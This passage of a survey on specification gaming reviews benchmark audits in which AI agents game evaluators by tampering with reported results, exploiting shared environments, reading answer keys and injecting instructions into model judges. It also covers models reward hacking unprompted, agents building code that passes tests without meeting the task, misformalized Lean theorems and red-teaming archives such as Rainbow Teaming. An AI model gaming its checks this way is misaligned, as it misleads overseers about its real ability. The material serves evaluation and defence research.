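1. In reconnaissance, the agent reads the benchmark's code, finds where the scores come from and maps every point at which the evaluated model's output reaches the evaluator.
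2. In the flaw scan, it checks the code against eight classes of flaw that the researchers drew from past incidents. It records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Standard code-analysis tools help with patterns that are easy to search for.
3. In exploit construction, it writes an attack that should get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks, then runs and improves it.

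The attack must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. These rules exclude editing the scores beforehand. They also let the researchers test each attack directly, because the benchmark itself reports the score.

The audit covered ten benchmarks with more than 8,600 tasks in total, spanning software engineering, machine learning, web browsing, desktop use, networks and command-line work. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws. The table lists the eight classes of flaw and the benchmarks in which each was a major flaw, meaning one that directly enabled the main exploit.

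| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Major flaw in |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal Bench |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| Code execution in the evaluator | The evaluator runs text that the agent wrote | NetArena, AgentBench |
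| Prompt injection | The agent's answer can give instructions to a model acting as judge | None |
| Weak string matching | A loose text comparison accepts wrong answers | WebArena |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | The check tests an easier property than the one intended | MLE-Bench |
| Trust in untrusted output | The score depends on results that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
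| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't require | None |

The exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit hacked less than 90 percent of the tasks, because they vary more and it worked on one group of them.

Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The high scores came from flaws that affected nearly every task, chiefly poor isolation and trust in results that the agent could alter. These scores therefore reveal little about whether the criteria for individual tasks were well written, because an agent that can change the reported results can pass even a careful test suite.

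Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. After one round, nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, it found new exploits, and only four of the ten repairs had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench remained highly vulnerable. The researchers attribute this to designs in which the agent and evaluator share an environment, a flaw that patching the code can't fix.

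Three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks to below 10 percent in the four benchmarks that responded well (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit. A different attacker might still find one, because BenchJack both guided the repairs and measured their success.

### How many terminal tasks have loopholes?

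Three teams with overlapping members have published counts from an audit of five collections of command-line tasks. The largest, SETA, was generated automatically, and the other four belong to the Terminal Bench family. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, none of which had access to the verifier's source code. A language model classified solutions as hacks or honest, and people checked some of its decisions.

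| | Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks audited | 1,860 | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Hackable tasks | 331 | 323 | 409 |
| From SETA | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| From the Terminal Bench family | 90 | 85 | 171 |
| From Terminal Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 14 | 13 | 47 |

The task totals differ because the figure of 1,968 counts 108 shared tasks twice, as Bercovich and colleagues explain. Removing the duplicates leaves 1,860 tasks, which would make the June count 17.4 percent of the total instead of 16.4 percent.

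Duplicates can't explain the rise from 323 to 409 tasks. The SETA count is the same in both papers, so all 86 additional tasks come from the Terminal Bench family. Terminal Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in either case, yet its count rises from 13 to 47. Stronger attackers can't explain the rise either. Both papers name the same three models and report 4,848 passing runs, of which 3,632 were hacks, so the number of tasks covered should also be the same.

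The appendix to the October paper describes the audit again but gives no reason for the higher count of 409. A looser standard of confirmation doesn't obviously account for it, because 409 exceeds even the 395 tasks that had shown at least one hack in the April audit before closer testing reduced them to 331. The two published figures for Terminal Bench 2.0, 15 and 53 percent, support very different opinions of the benchmark. Until someone reconciles them, the April dataset is the safer reference because it includes the attack runs for each task it lists.

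Even a consistent count of loopholes would depend on the model looking for them as well as on the tests. On Rajan's 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found loopholes in 22.4 percent, while Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8 percent with the same prompt. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that *Terminal Bench 2.1* revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review, so neither figure describes the current tasks.

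Some recent benchmarks have been harder to hack. Rajan gave Sonnet 5.5 two attempts at each of the 62 tasks in Terminal Bench 4.1, one without seeing the verifier and one after reading it. The model hacked 2 tasks, both only after reading the verifier. But it hacked 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, even though the maintainers had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring tasks.

### Gaming without an instruction

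Instructing a model to pass the check without doing the task can show that a loophole exists, but not how often a model would use it while trying to do the task. In the eight settings described earlier, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the highest rates of unprompted gaming in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. These models date from 2025, so the ranking may not apply to their successors.

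Five of the eight settings involve no coding. In one of these, a customer-service model decides when to send customers a link for rating its performance. The researchers measure gaming by how much more often the model withholds the link from hostile customers than from friendly ones. This difference appears only across multiple conversations, so a search that examined one run at a time would miss the loophole.

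Training on reasoning tasks increased gaming by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. All the models tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed more at the higher level, but the difference was often small and varied between settings. Letting a model decline the task, or telling it not to exploit particular features, reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

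A model may also game a specification by treating its tests as the definition of success. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library, and judged the result with 222 hidden tests run on a demonstration page that had to use the library. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them.

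In another twelve runs, the agents could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Eleven agents ran the tests, and each passed 221 or 222 of them. In seven of those eleven runs, however, the agent put at least one major function directly into the demonstration page, while the library's version was missing or unused. One agent delivered no library. To confirm that library code was unused, the researchers disabled it and found that the test results didn't change.

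A correct library would have passed all 222 tests, but the tests were too weak because they couldn't detect where the working code was. Pass-or-fail feedback was enough to lead agents to this loophole, even though some were explicitly told to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal.

Ordinary use may expose far fewer loopholes than an instructed search. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's gamer hacked 9 of 112 tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches from leading models on the benchmark's public leaderboard, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9 percent. This is a lower bound, because Rajan counted a patch only if running it revealed a difference and several model reviews agreed that it was wrong. Rajan notes that another auditing tool, TestJack, rejected 43.5 percent of passing DeepSWE runs under different rules and with different models.

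Instructed search is more useful than unprompted runs for a draft specification because the engineer wants to know what φ permits. Unprompted runs are still worth examining, since an agent that believes it has finished the task may use a loophole that an agent deliberately gaming the check wouldn't think of as a trick.

### From test programs to temporal logic

None of these audits tested a temporal-logic specification, so their findings apply to one only to the extent that its weaknesses resemble those of test programs. The exploit classes in *Terminal Wrench* give some indication of how similar the weaknesses are. A run can belong to several classes. The last column gives what may be the closest robot equivalent of each class.

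| Class of exploit | Runs, out of 3,632 hacks | Nearest counterpart in temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation: passes the tests with no real logic | 2,243 | Vacuous satisfaction |
| Fabricated output | 1,071 | Making a label true without the fact it stands for |
| Constraint loophole: meets the letter of the task but not its intent | 849 | Harming something φ never mentions |
| Reading the answers or the verifier | 529 | Little, since φ has no answer key |
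| Replacing system tools | 428 | None, if the checker runs where the agent can't reach it |
| Manipulating timers or scores | 236 | Interfering with a sensor or clock behind a label |

The results for hollow implementations and constraint loopholes seem most likely to carry over, because they depend on what the specification leaves out. BenchJack's near-perfect scores are a poor guide, because a program that evaluates φ on a recorded trace doesn't need to run the agent's code, so the designer can avoid many of the flaws behind those scores. But the trace still depends on the labeling function, and a robot that can cover its own camera can influence the evidence, much like a coding agent that can alter its test results.

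Temporal logic also makes some parts of the search easier. A formula may be one line long, while a test suite can run to hundreds, and a standard tool can determine whether a proposed trace satisfies the formula. If the model misreads φ and proposes a trace that violates it, the tool will reject the trace. But the tool won't reveal a loophole that the model overlooks because of the same misreading. Greenman's surveys showed that people often misread these formulas, but the coding audits didn't measure how often language models do.

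Carrying out the idea is harder. A coding agent can usually write and run its own exploit, but a model that suggests covering a lens may be unable to control the robot's arm. An engineer could add a proposition, *lens_covered*, and use a planner or reinforcement learner to look for a way to satisfy φ ∧ F lens_covered. The model's guess would then guide the search for a physically possible behavior.

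Language models may also fail to notice that a specification is simply too loose. Rajan tested this on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose verifiers check scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. An agent with up to an hour per task and no access to the tests failed to hack any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then altered the reference results for 40 tasks in simple ways, such as scaling them or adding noise. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong results, including a map with every value multiplied by 1.34. The one-shot attacks had hacked none of those five tasks.

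A comparable mistake in temporal logic would be to write a deadline of ten minutes when one minute was meant. A gamer looking for a clever way to avoid the cleaning might never report this mistake, but an engineer could expose it by taking a good run, delaying the scrubbing by nine minutes and checking whether the run still satisfies φ.

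## Theorem provers and wrongly formalized statements

Mathematicians who use Lean, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, have much the same problem as the designer of the cleaning robot. They write a theorem in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks whether a proposed proof establishes it. The formal statement is the specification φ, a proof is a behavior that satisfies it, and the kernel is part of the verifier. The intent is the informal problem, which is not given to the kernel. If the formal statement is weaker than the informal problem, its proof is a loophole.

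An automated prover looks for any proof the kernel will accept, so it can game a wrongly formalized statement without special instructions. A proof much easier than the informal problem warrants suggests that the formal statement is too weak. The prover can also try to prove the statement's negation. If it succeeds, the statement is too strong, because it is false and has no proof. Most of the searches described so far detect only specifications that are too weak.

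### Proofs that are too easy

Suppose someone wants to formalize the claim that, for any natural number n, if n − 5 is negative, then n² is less than 25. They write the first line below, and a prover supplies the second.

```lean
theorem small_square (n : ℕ) (h : n - 5 < 0) : n ^ 2 < 25 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

The hypothesis is h, and the conclusion comes after the last colon of the first line. The proof works as follows.

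1. The type ℕ has no negative numbers, so Lean defines subtraction on it to stop at zero. For example, 3 − 5 is 0.
2. The hypothesis n − 5 < 0 is therefore false for every n, which follows from the library fact Nat.not_lt_zero.
3. The function absurd combines h with its refutation and returns any conclusion at all.

The proof doesn't involve squares, so it would also work if the conclusion were n² = 1000. This is another case of vacuous satisfaction, which the replacement test detects by changing the conclusion to False. If the prover still succeeds, the hypotheses contradict each other. Writing the hypothesis as n < 5 fixes the theorem.

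*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a similar mistake in an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. In one problem, a hypothesis was meant to make N the smallest period of W by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But the Lean definition counted 0 as a period of anything, so nothing could satisfy the hypotheses and the theorem had a trivial proof.

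A statement with consistent hypotheses can still be too weak. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detects some of these statements by having a prover try several answers to a problem that has only one. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the statement is wrong. For example, one problem asks how many children shared 12 candies if each child got 4. The Lean version required only that the answer divide 12, so both 3 and 6 passed.

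Lin and colleagues trained their provers with twice the usual reward for a proof that works for two answers. In one comparison, a 1.7-billion-parameter prover trained this way flagged 2.7 percent of the statements, while a 119-billion-parameter prover without this training flagged 1.9 percent. Across all runs on statements from three open translation models, the test flagged 225 statements, or 6.1 percent. Two language-model judges agreed that 187 of these were unfaithful to the original problem and that 17 were faithful. Both judges changed their verdicts on all 17 when the researchers told them that two answers had passed.

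A suspiciously easy proof can also come from a fault in the checking software. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let the search command `apply?` report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs claimed by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. An engineer should therefore recheck an easy proof with a strict, up-to-date checker before concluding that the statement was formalized wrongly.

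### Proofs of the negation

Ax-Prover is a system of language-model agents that write Lean proofs using search and error-checking tools. Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) tested it on a sample from NuminaMath-LEAN, a collection of about 104,000 competition problems, most of them translated into Lean by a model. According to one theorem, four different primes, each equal to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 9, add up to 190. The only primes on that list are 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 17. The theorem was probably a mistranslation of a problem about four two-digit primes that together use each of those digits once, such as 23, 47, 59 and 61, which do add up to 190.

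Ax-Prover reported that the premises were contradictory and that the sum had to be 17. The researchers then negated the conclusion, and the system proved the new version.

The premises were in fact consistent, because 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy them. If nothing had satisfied them, Ax-Prover could have proved both the original theorem and the version with the negated conclusion. Proving the negated conclusion from the same premises therefore refutes a theorem only if some example satisfies those premises. Negating the whole theorem is a safer test, because proving that negation requires showing that such an example exists.

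In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) used a coding agent to formalize part of the theory of machine learning in about 30,000 lines of Lean. The AI reviewed its own work several times but missed three false statements, which remained until a person built counterexamples.

- One statement used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on an integral, although the function could rise and fall. To see how this can fail, take x(1 − x) between 0 and 1. A rectangle with the function's height at 0 has area 0, but the integral is 1/6.
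- Another required a limit on how many more balls it takes to cover a set when their radius is halved. No general limit exists. If n points are all 1.5 apart, one ball of radius 2 centered on any of them covers them all, but covering them with balls of radius 1 centered on the points takes n balls.
- The third was an either-or claim that was false for some parameter values.

In each case the agent kept returning *sorry*, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and suggested increasingly drastic rewrites. Zhang and colleagues recommend rechecking the statement when *sorry* persists. But in the same project, the agent also kept returning *sorry* for a true theorem until the researchers explained how to handle a difficult step. A missing proof therefore doesn't show whether a statement is false, whereas a proof of the negation would have settled any of the three false cases. *OEIS Open* (2026),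 a study of conjectures about integer sequences, notes that a conjecture could also be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation can be proved.

### Defects in theorem benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, 10,318 problems in total. Some of their tools look for known hazards, such as subtraction on natural numbers or division by a number that could be zero (Lean defines x/0 as 0). When a tool finds a hazard, it tries to prove that the dangerous case cannot arise, and reports the hazard if the proof fails. Others look for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses.

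The audit produced 4,833 findings, but only 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. The findings included 79 counterexamples and 199 uses of an axiom or a placeholder for a proof, all 199 in a benchmark called ProverBench. If a file declares a theorem as an axiom, a prover can "prove" the theorem by citing the axiom. The totals count copies of the same benchmark separately, so they don't give an error rate.

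A proof can also show that a suspected error in a formal statement is harmless. The audit lists as a defect a linear-algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the requirement that a vector space be finite-dimensional. It calls this requirement essential, but the result holds for every vector space, given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes. A proof of the more general Lean version would have shown that the requirement was unnecessary.

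The researchers also corrected 20 statements with mechanically proven defects and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the original versions, which were unprovable. One solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Both provers therefore failed on most of the corrected statements too, which is another reason not to infer much from a failed search.

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 problems in miniF2F, an older benchmark of competition mathematics. They found that the formal and informal versions did not match for more than half the problems, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements. Only 16 problems were unprovable, so even a perfect search for disproofs would have missed most of the defects. Many of the other defects made the problem easier, for example by leaving out part of the goal or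 adding a helpful assumption.

These simplifications raised scores substantially. Ospanov and colleagues paired a model that translates problems into Lean with a prover. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5 percent of the original test problems, but the score fell to 49.2 percent when people gave no credit for oversimplified problems. On a corrected version of the benchmark, the two figures were 74.2 and 69.7 percent. Automated review was also unreliable. A language-model judge accepted about 97 percent of another translator's statements, while human reviewers accepted about 66 percent.

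### Misformalized open problems

Nobody knows in advance whether an open conjecture is true or how hard its proof should be. A benchmark from the research group Epoch AI therefore accepts either a proof or a disproof for each of its 68 open problems, all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A disproof may be a genuine discovery. In 2026, for example, a formal proof confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, using a Lean statement that people had written beforehand.

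That statement came from a collection run by Google DeepMind and described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). The collection has 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Automated provers such as DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly try to prove and disprove statements throughout the collection. People who inspect the results mostly find misformalized statements rather than new mathematics. The maintainers have fixed 291 such errors.

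| Kind of error | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting part of the problem | 140 | The vertex set of a graph was fixed in advance instead of being free to choose |
| Missing a subtlety in how Lean represents objects | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" included the zeros above a polynomial's degree, so no polynomial qualified |
| Missing an unstated convention | 23 | The source meant "for all sufficiently large N" |
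| Repeating an error from the literature | 15 | "Exactly ℵ₀" appeared where an earlier paper had "at most ℵ₀" |
| Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket put "= ∞" inside a limit |
| Formalizing a source that was itself mathematically wrong | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 lacked an upper bound |

Reviewers and outside mathematicians contributed to these corrections too, so the total doesn't measure what the provers found.

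AlphaProof helped expose an error in a draft of Erdős Problem 918. The draft required a graph in which certain subgraphs need exactly ℵ₀ colors, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of natural numbers. AlphaProof found a trivial solution, which led the researchers to compare two papers by Erdős from the 1960s. Only the earlier paper explicitly allowed ℵ₀ colors or fewer, and the corrected statement follows it.

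Erdős Problem 124 was a more public case. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the collection's version to Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, which solved it within hours. In Nguyễn's 2025 forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for an expert to confirm that the Lean statement was right before people got too excited. The statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The problem was easy because this version lacked a key condition, which Erdős had included in only one of the three papers where he stated the problem. Without that condition, it follows from a known result. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization, but the omission was already in Erdős's papers.

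The original Lean version of Problem 728, like its source, lacked a condition needed to rule out a trivial solution. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. The Lean version asked whether, for any positive ε and C, there are a, b and n such that a and b are greater than εn and the gap is greater than C log n. For any ε below 1, a = b = n is a solution when n is large, because the divisibility condition becomes "n! n! divides n! n!" and the gap is n, which exceeds C log n.

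The corrected version restricts ε to small values and also requires the gap to be less than C′ log n for any chosen C′ greater than C, which rules out this solution. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found a proof of a similarly corrected version, which Sothanaphan (2026) explains in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. The proof needs a counting argument, rather than a one-line substitution, to find a number whose digits have the right properties in many prime bases at once.

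The collection's maintainers now check by hand that any result for an open conjecture settles the intended problem. They also send corrections to the original sources, and the maintainer of the Erdős problems website regularly clarifies the informal versions in response.

### Wrong statements that are just as hard

Neither signal appears if a wrong statement is true and about as hard to prove as the right one. Suppose someone formalizes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "difference" instead of "sum". The new statement is also an old and very difficult conjecture. A prover's failure on it would not reveal the mistake, and a success would produce a long and impressive proof of the wrong theorem.

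An audit of *Formal Conjectures* suggests that such errors are common. In a random sample of 100 statements not labeled as open research problems, at least 14 were unfaithful to the original. Seven of the 14 had a different meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were unprovable as written. The other three were weaker than intended, and at most two of them had a trivial shortcut. Even a perfect prover would therefore have produced clear evidence of an error in only about six of the 14. In its published runs, AlphaProof did not disprove any of the 100 statements, including the four unprovable ones.

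*OEIS Open* argues that conjectures about integer sequences are relatively safe to formalize because they generally involve only integers and elementary operations. Other areas of mathematics depend on long chains of library definitions, and a mistake can occur at any step.

Small test lemmas can catch some of the errors that proof search misses, much as specification-testing proofs do for Dafny contracts. In the Goldbach example, a lemma could check that the primes 2 and 2 satisfy the condition for 4. It would fail for the mistaken version because 2 − 2 is 0. *Formal Conjectures* includes 2,144 similar test statements, which can expose a bad definition even when no prover is close to settling the main conjecture.

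## Searching for many different behaviors instead of one best behavior

A theorem prover stops once the kernel accepts a proof, and an optimizer stops once nothing it tries scores higher. Each gives the engineer one result, although a weak specification usually has many loopholes. The cleaning robot can satisfy G(dirt_seen → F clean) every time by covering its lens, by parking in front of a clean wall or by staying in a clean storeroom. A learner that finds the first loophole can't score higher by finding the other two. If the engineer sees only the covered lens, they may simply forbid covering it. Seeing all three behaviors makes them more likely to notice the underlying mistake, which is that the specification depends on what the robot sees, and the robot controls that.

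Repeating the search with new random seeds may not turn up many different behaviors. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained a simulated hockey player to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the video game NHL 26. They were looking for tricks that beat the goalie too easily. In 20 separate training runs, the player learned only two strategies, a snapshot from the left in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven.

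The researchers then trained a series of players and withheld the reward for strategies that earlier players had found. A goal earned no reward if the player shot from within two meters of an earlier strategy's average position and used the same type of shot. Ten rounds produced ten different strategies in 14 hours on one computer. The researchers showed their first results to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found. In a longer run of 30 rounds, usable strategies gradually became rarer, and the last 11 rounds produced only three.

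This is close to a gaming search, because every strategy satisfies the rule for scoring and the developers must decide which ones to accept. The main difference is that they would fix the goalie rather than the rule.

### Novelty search

Novelty search rewards a behavior for differing from earlier ones and ignores the objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that an objective can lead a search into a dead end, because the steps toward a solution may at first appear to lead away from it. In their experiments, novelty search solved a deceptive maze in fewer attempts than a search that rewarded progress toward the exit, and it produced two-legged robots that walked farther.

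The method needs a behavior descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarizes what a policy did. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2018), in *Quality Diversity Through Surprise*, give the novelty of behavior i as

n(i) = (1/k) Σ d(b_i, b_j),

where b_i is its descriptor, d is a distance and the sum covers the k nearest behaviors in the current population and in an archive of earlier novel ones.

Suppose the cleaning robot's descriptor has two numbers, the distance it travels as a fraction of 100 meters and the share of time its camera is blocked. The archive holds three robots that cover their lenses, at (0, 1), (0.1, 1) and (0, 0.9). With k = 2, another such robot at (0.05, 1) has a novelty of 0.05. A robot that parks in front of a clean wall, at (0, 0), has a novelty of (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95, so the search keeps it and tries variations on it.

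Searching for novelty alone is a poor way to find loopholes, because behaviors can violate φ in countless new ways. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, mention constrained novelty search, a variant that looks for diversity among solutions that meet set conditions. In a search for specification gaming, the condition would be that the behavior satisfies φ.

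### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for the best behavior of each kind. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*.

1. The engineer chooses a few descriptors and divides the range of each into bands. The bands form a grid of cells.
2. The program runs some random policies, measures their descriptors and assigns each policy to a cell.
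3. If the cell is empty, the policy goes in. If another policy is already there, the program keeps the one with the higher quality score. The survivor is the cell's elite.
4. The program picks an elite from any cell, makes a slightly altered copy, runs it and returns to step 3.

A policy competes only with others in its own cell, so a mediocre one can survive if it does something unusual. Its altered copies may then reach cells that no other policy has reached.

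Before step 3, a gaming search must also check each policy against φ and admit only those that satisfy it. When the budget runs out, the engineer sends one behavior per cell to the intent oracle. Random policies may all violate φ at first, so it makes sense to store near misses in a separate archive and vary those too. Some elites will also depend on simulator bugs, as some evolved creatures did when they exploited physics errors, so the engineer still has to replay the elites.

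### A small grid for the cleaning robot

Suppose an engineer tests each policy in 100 ten-minute episodes and admits it if it satisfies φ in at least 95 of them. The quality score is the number of episodes in which it does. The descriptors are the average distance traveled and the average share of time that something blocks the camera. After a long search, the grid might look like this:

| | Camera blocked under 10% of the time | Blocked 10–90% | Blocked over 90% |
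|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 20 m** | Parks facing a clean wall | Covers its lens until the night cleaner has finished | Covers its lens and waits |
| **20 m or more** | Drives laps of a clean storeroom | Covers its lens whenever it nears a dirty patch | Covers its lens and scrubs the whole floor from a stored map |

All six policies satisfy φ in every episode, so an optimizer that scored only φ could have returned any of them. Five are loopholes, but the one in the bottom right corner leaves the floor clean, and the engineer may well accept it. A blocked camera is therefore not enough to show that a policy is a loophole.

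The grid also helps the engineer judge a repair. A rule against covering the lens would eliminate three of the loopholes, but it would leave the ones involving the wall and the storeroom. It would also exclude the robot that uses a map to scrub.

The honest cleaner is missing because the robot in the storeroom replaced it. The honest cleaner entered the bottom left cell early in the search with a score of 99, and the storeroom robot later scored 100. A loophole can be lost in the same way. Suppose another robot backs up and drops a mat over the dirt without looking at it, and this works in 98 episodes. It belongs in the same cell as the higher-scoring storeroom robot, so the engineer never sees it. Using narrower bands or keeping several policies per cell would help.

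Averages can also mislead. A robot that covers its lens throughout half the episodes and never in the rest would land in the middle column. Fuchs and colleagues had a similar problem with a hockey player that shot from two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots fell outside the two-meter circle around its average position, so later players could still earn rewards for similar shots.

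### Tests on learned policies

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, were early to apply quality-diversity search to testing learned policies. They searched for failures rather than for behavior that satisfies a specification. They kept the policy fixed and varied the starting situation, such as the obstacles in front of a walking robot.

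The researchers compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and with MDPFuzz, an existing fuzzer for policies. They gave each method 5,000 tests per task and repeated everything with ten random seeds. MAP-Elites searched for situations in which the policy earned little reward and stored them in a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The descriptors that defined the grid differed by task. For a spacecraft, they were the horizontal position and vertical speed at which it first touched the ground. The table shows the number of failures found, compared with random testing.

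| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Walking over obstacles | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Driving a taxi on a grid | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

The gain in diversity was less consistent. In the landing task, MAP-Elites found failures in 189 percent more cells than random testing did, and novelty search in 138 percent more. In the other two tasks, neither differed significantly from random testing. Even in the landing task, the final states of the failed runs were up to 30 percent closer together than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different ways but then crashed into the same edge of the landscape.

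The choice of descriptors also affected how many failures the search found. Across four pairs of descriptors for the walking robot, novelty search found anywhere from about 20 percent fewer failures than random testing to 90 percent more. MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing with every pair, by 11.5 to 30 percent.

A later comparison was less favorable to MAP-Elites. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) tested Mazouni's version on well-trained policies that failed in fewer than 0.5 percent of random tests. In three of four tasks, MAP-Elites took longer on average than random testing to find a first failure. For a policy balancing a pole on a cart, it needed 1,617 tests, compared with 492 for random testing, and it missed one group of failures. Every successful run in that task earned the same reward, so the reward could not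 guide the search toward failures. A gaming search has the same difficulty if its only feedback is whether each run satisfies φ. Starting from policies that a reinforcement learner has already trained to satisfy φ may work better.

The low diversity reported for MAP-Elites was in the starting situations. MAP-Elites may still have found varied behavior, which is its aim, because similar starting situations can produce quite different behavior.

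Other recent tests support the case for rewarding diversity directly. In a driving task in *DreamTest* (2026), a genetic search, which repeatedly alters its best candidates, found an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 of them were exact repeats. The method in *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) optimizes for both diversity and the likelihood of failure. It found up to 83 percent more unique failures in a self-driving task and up to 40 percent more in a parking task than an earlier tool that optimized only for failure.

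### A test on a gameable reward

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, came closer to a gaming search. They targeted a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a written solution to a mathematics problem. They searched for edits to correct solutions that made the final answer wrong but raised the overall score. Their grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes, and each method could try 45 edits per solution.

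A search for the single largest increase found exploits in only 3 cells, while MAP-Elites found them in 10. But random edits and an exhaustive search of the grid each found exploits in 12. The experiment therefore shows that looking for variety is useful, but it gives no reason to prefer MAP-Elites on a grid this small.

Different cells can also contain much the same loophole. The main exploit was padding, which works because the overall score is the average over all steps. Adding m steps with an average score of u to a solution of k steps with an average of r changes the score by

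m/(k + m) × (u − r).

When the score is the average over all steps, adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.7 raises it by 0.1, even if the added steps are pointless. When Shihab and Afrin used the lowest step score instead of the average, the number of exploits fell from 44 to 1, even though the 44 had been spread over ten cells.

A nearly full grid can still miss the worst loophole. The researchers built an artificial grid of 576 cells and knew the severity of the worst exploit in each one. MAP-Elites reached 96 percent of the cells. After the researchers repaired all of those, the worst remaining exploit was still 62 percent as severe as the worst original one. Estimating how many loopholes remain undiscovered requires other methods.

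### Archives for language models

Language models can vary a behavior described in words, so MAP-Elites can search over text. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, uses this approach to collect prompts that make another language model behave badly. Its grid has risk categories on one axis and attack styles on the other. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, a language model rewrites prompts from the archive, a judge compares each new prompt with the one already in the cell, and a filter removes prompts too similar to their parents.

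*RainbowPlus* (2025) extends this idea by keeping several prompts per cell and scoring new ones in batches instead of comparing them in pairs. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the method to agents that take actions, and uses records of what the agent did to guide the next attack. It also measures how much the prompts in its 64-cell archive differ from one another, because prompts in different cells may still be very similar.

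*Manifold of Failure* (2026) shows that the number of filled cells can be a poor measure of how many serious failures a search has found. MAP-Elites filled 72 percent of the grid for GPT-5-Mini but found no serious failures, while for GPT-OSS-20B it filled only 36 percent and found 146 cells with serious failures.

These methods look for inputs that make another model fail, and none of the four projects tested a formal specification. But an engineer could adapt the design so that a language model generates behaviors that satisfy φ but violate its intent. One axis could be the kind of loophole, such as avoiding a trigger or postponing a task, and the other could be the proposition it exploits. If the cell for postponing *clean* were empty, the engineer would give the model an elite from another cell and prompt it for a version that fits the empty one. The model might generate a behavior in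 which a robot leaves the floor dirty all day and scrubs it just before the episode ends.

### What the descriptors leave out

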